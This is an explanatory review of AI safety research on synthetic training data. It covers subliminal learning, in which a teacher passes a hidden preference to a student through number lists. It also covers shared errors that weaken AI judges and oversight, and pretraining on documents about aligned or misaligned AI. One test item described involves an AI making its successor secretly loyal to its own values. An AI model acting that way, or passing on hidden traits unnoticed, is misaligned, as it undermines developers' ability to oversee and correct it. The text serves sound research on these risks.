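A teacher model can also pass on a trait that nobody can see in the data, an effect that Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which researchers tell a teacher that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They remove any output that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

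Cloud and colleagues gave a theoretical explanation that requires teacher and student to start from the same model. A simplified version considers small changes in the weights. Let δ be the change that gave the teacher its preference, and let J describe how small changes in the weights affect the model's outputs on number prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by Jδ. If the student takes a small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJδ. The overlap of this step with the teacher's change is

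δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The step therefore never points away from the teacher, even though the training data has nothing to do with cats. If the student starts from different weights, the difference in outputs does not have this form and the guarantee does not hold.

Later experiments indicate that a shared starting model makes the effect much stronger but is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small base models whose initial weights and training data they could compare. They counted how many students had a stronger preference than every control student. The control students were trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The last column gives the median increase in the probability of naming the animal among the students counted.

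| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Much of the signal may simply be how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that appeared at the same frequencies, students of three Pythia models still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, compared with 5% to 36% for OLMo models. The effect also depends on pretraining. In Pythia models, it was weak at earlier checkpoints and then increased sharply, even though teachers at the early checkpoints had learned the preference almost perfectly.

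Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Nief and colleagues argue that it is an artefact of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. A student's probability of naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the test used the same system prompt as training, but only to 12.9% with no system prompt. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) also found little transfer with full fine-tuning at any learning rate. Tang and colleagues observed transfer with full fine-tuning, but in a model with only 160 million parameters. Their strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that had damaged the student's language ability.

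All these experiments fine-tuned students that already had some pretraining, and nearly all tested preferences for things like animals, so they are weak evidence that a new model trained on a different teacher's text will inherit its goals unnoticed. The risk is more plausible when a developer uses an assistant to generate data for the next version of the same base model. It may also be greater when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, as in some forms of distillation. Tang and colleagues tested that method and found that students sharing the teacher's starting model did not consistently pick up more of its preferences, although much of the transfer came from the probabilities of animal words.

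### When judge and student share a teacher

A teacher model can pass on ordinary errors through the plain content of its lessons, without a hidden channel. If a lesson mistakenly states that a medicine is safe in pregnancy, any model trained on it can learn the error.

Checking the teacher's answers against each other removes only some of these errors. When Abdin and colleagues lacked reliable solutions to questions they had collected, they had a model answer several times and used the most common answer. Suppose a teacher chooses between two answers and is right 60% of the time. The majority of 15 attempts is right about 79% of the time. If a misconception makes the teacher right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 21% of the time. Voting therefore makes errors more common in the student's training data on questions the teacher usually gets wrong.

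This becomes a problem for oversight when the judge has learned from the same teacher as the student. Suppose the student and the judge each decide whether claims are true, and each is wrong about 10% of them. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong about 1% of claims and both right about 81%, so only 1.2% of the claims they agree on are wrong. If half of each model's errors are instead shared errors inherited from the teacher, that figure rises to 5.8%. It stays at 5.8% if a third model with the same teacher is added and all three must agree. If all three models' errors were independent, it would be about 0.14%.

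*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measured how similar real models' mistakes are. Its measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the probability that two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question when each samples its answer from its own probabilities, and c_exp is the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. Without this correction, any two accurate models would look similar because both are usually right. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum. For example, two models that give the correct option an average probability of 0.8 on four-option questions should agree 65.3% of the time by chance (0.8² + 0.2²/3). If they agree 75% of the time, κ is about 0.28.

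Nine language models then judged answers by 39 models to difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation reflects ability, because good models resemble good judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers to be correct, and 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model answered 41% of questions correctly and the Llama model 51%.

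The study also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes. This held between models from different developers, so companies reusing their own models cannot fully explain it. A shared teacher model, overlapping web data or similar training methods could each contribute, but the study did not test which did. Its results are correlations, and most of the models predate the heavy use of synthetic text in 2026.

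Shared errors would weaken several of the methods. In Constitutional AI, a judge would approve the mistakes it would have made. In debate, the critic might miss flaws, and by Young's argument two debaters who know the same things have little to add to each other. In weak-to-strong training, the student would lose the part of its gain that comes from the supervisor's different knowledge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* estimated that a student could improve by up to 14.1 points if it used that knowledge fully, compared with 11.2 points from elicitation alone.

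Developers could reduce the problem by choosing a judge with a different teacher, or one trained mostly on human text. A low κ on questions with known answers would be some evidence that the judge's errors differ from those of the model it judges, but would not guarantee that they also differ on questions nobody can check.

### Writing the concepts into the data

Developers who generate synthetic data can also decide what it should teach about harm, honesty and AI, rather than relying on whatever people happened to write. In SYNTH, for example, 20% of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer, so that models learn not to answer everything confidently. The example reasoning also marks which steps are uncertain. When the researchers removed all the reasoning but kept the questions and answers, the model's TruthfulQA score fell by 9.1 points, while its factual recall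 hardly changed.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI systems affects how a model behaves. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. The data for one version included synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and acted well. The data for another included documents about AI systems that acted badly, and the data for a third had most discussion of AI removed.

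The test had 4,174 questions, each with two options. In one question, an AI designs its own successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned option. The researchers had generated documents about the situations in the first group of questions but not the second.

| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
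|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The result on held-out questions matters most, because it shows that the model had not just memorised the right choice for each situation. The effect also persisted after post-training. With a prompt asking the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained with text about aligned AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary version. Adding the documents only near the end of pretraining gave most of the benefit. Average performance on tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 points.

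Adding good examples worked better than removing discussion of AI. Tice and colleagues point out that many of their documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so the model learns about both options. After post-training, even the model trained on extra text about misaligned AI did better than the ordinary one. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. If so, overseers may want a model to have a clear concept of misbehaviour, rather than just little exposure to it.

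*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a related 2025 project, SafeLM, in which Maini and colleagues rewrote unsafe web documents as safer ones, added moral education and refusals, and marked harmful text with a special token. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues that such rewriting and filtering are not enough, because a model can generalise from safe data to unsafe behaviour. It proposes teaching the model, during pretraining, to stop regularly and reflect on safety. The bibliography of *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) lists 2026 work on related training by both OpenAI and Anthropic, so leading developers are at least studying the idea.

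The evidence is better for behaviour than for knowledge a supervisor could elicit. Tice and colleagues gave models short scenarios and measured which option they predicted an AI assistant would choose. They trained each type of model only once, and they did not test whether the models could recognise misaligned behaviour in another system's work, as a judge must. Their method also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in general.

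Models also generated most of the training documents and test questions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts about AI safety, and six other models wrote nearly 15 million documents about how to answer them. This makes it practical to teach a concept on a large scale, but the trained model learns the concept as those models represent it. If they all misrepresent what an honest AI would do, the same error will appear in both the documents and the answer key, and a model that learns the error will still score full marks.
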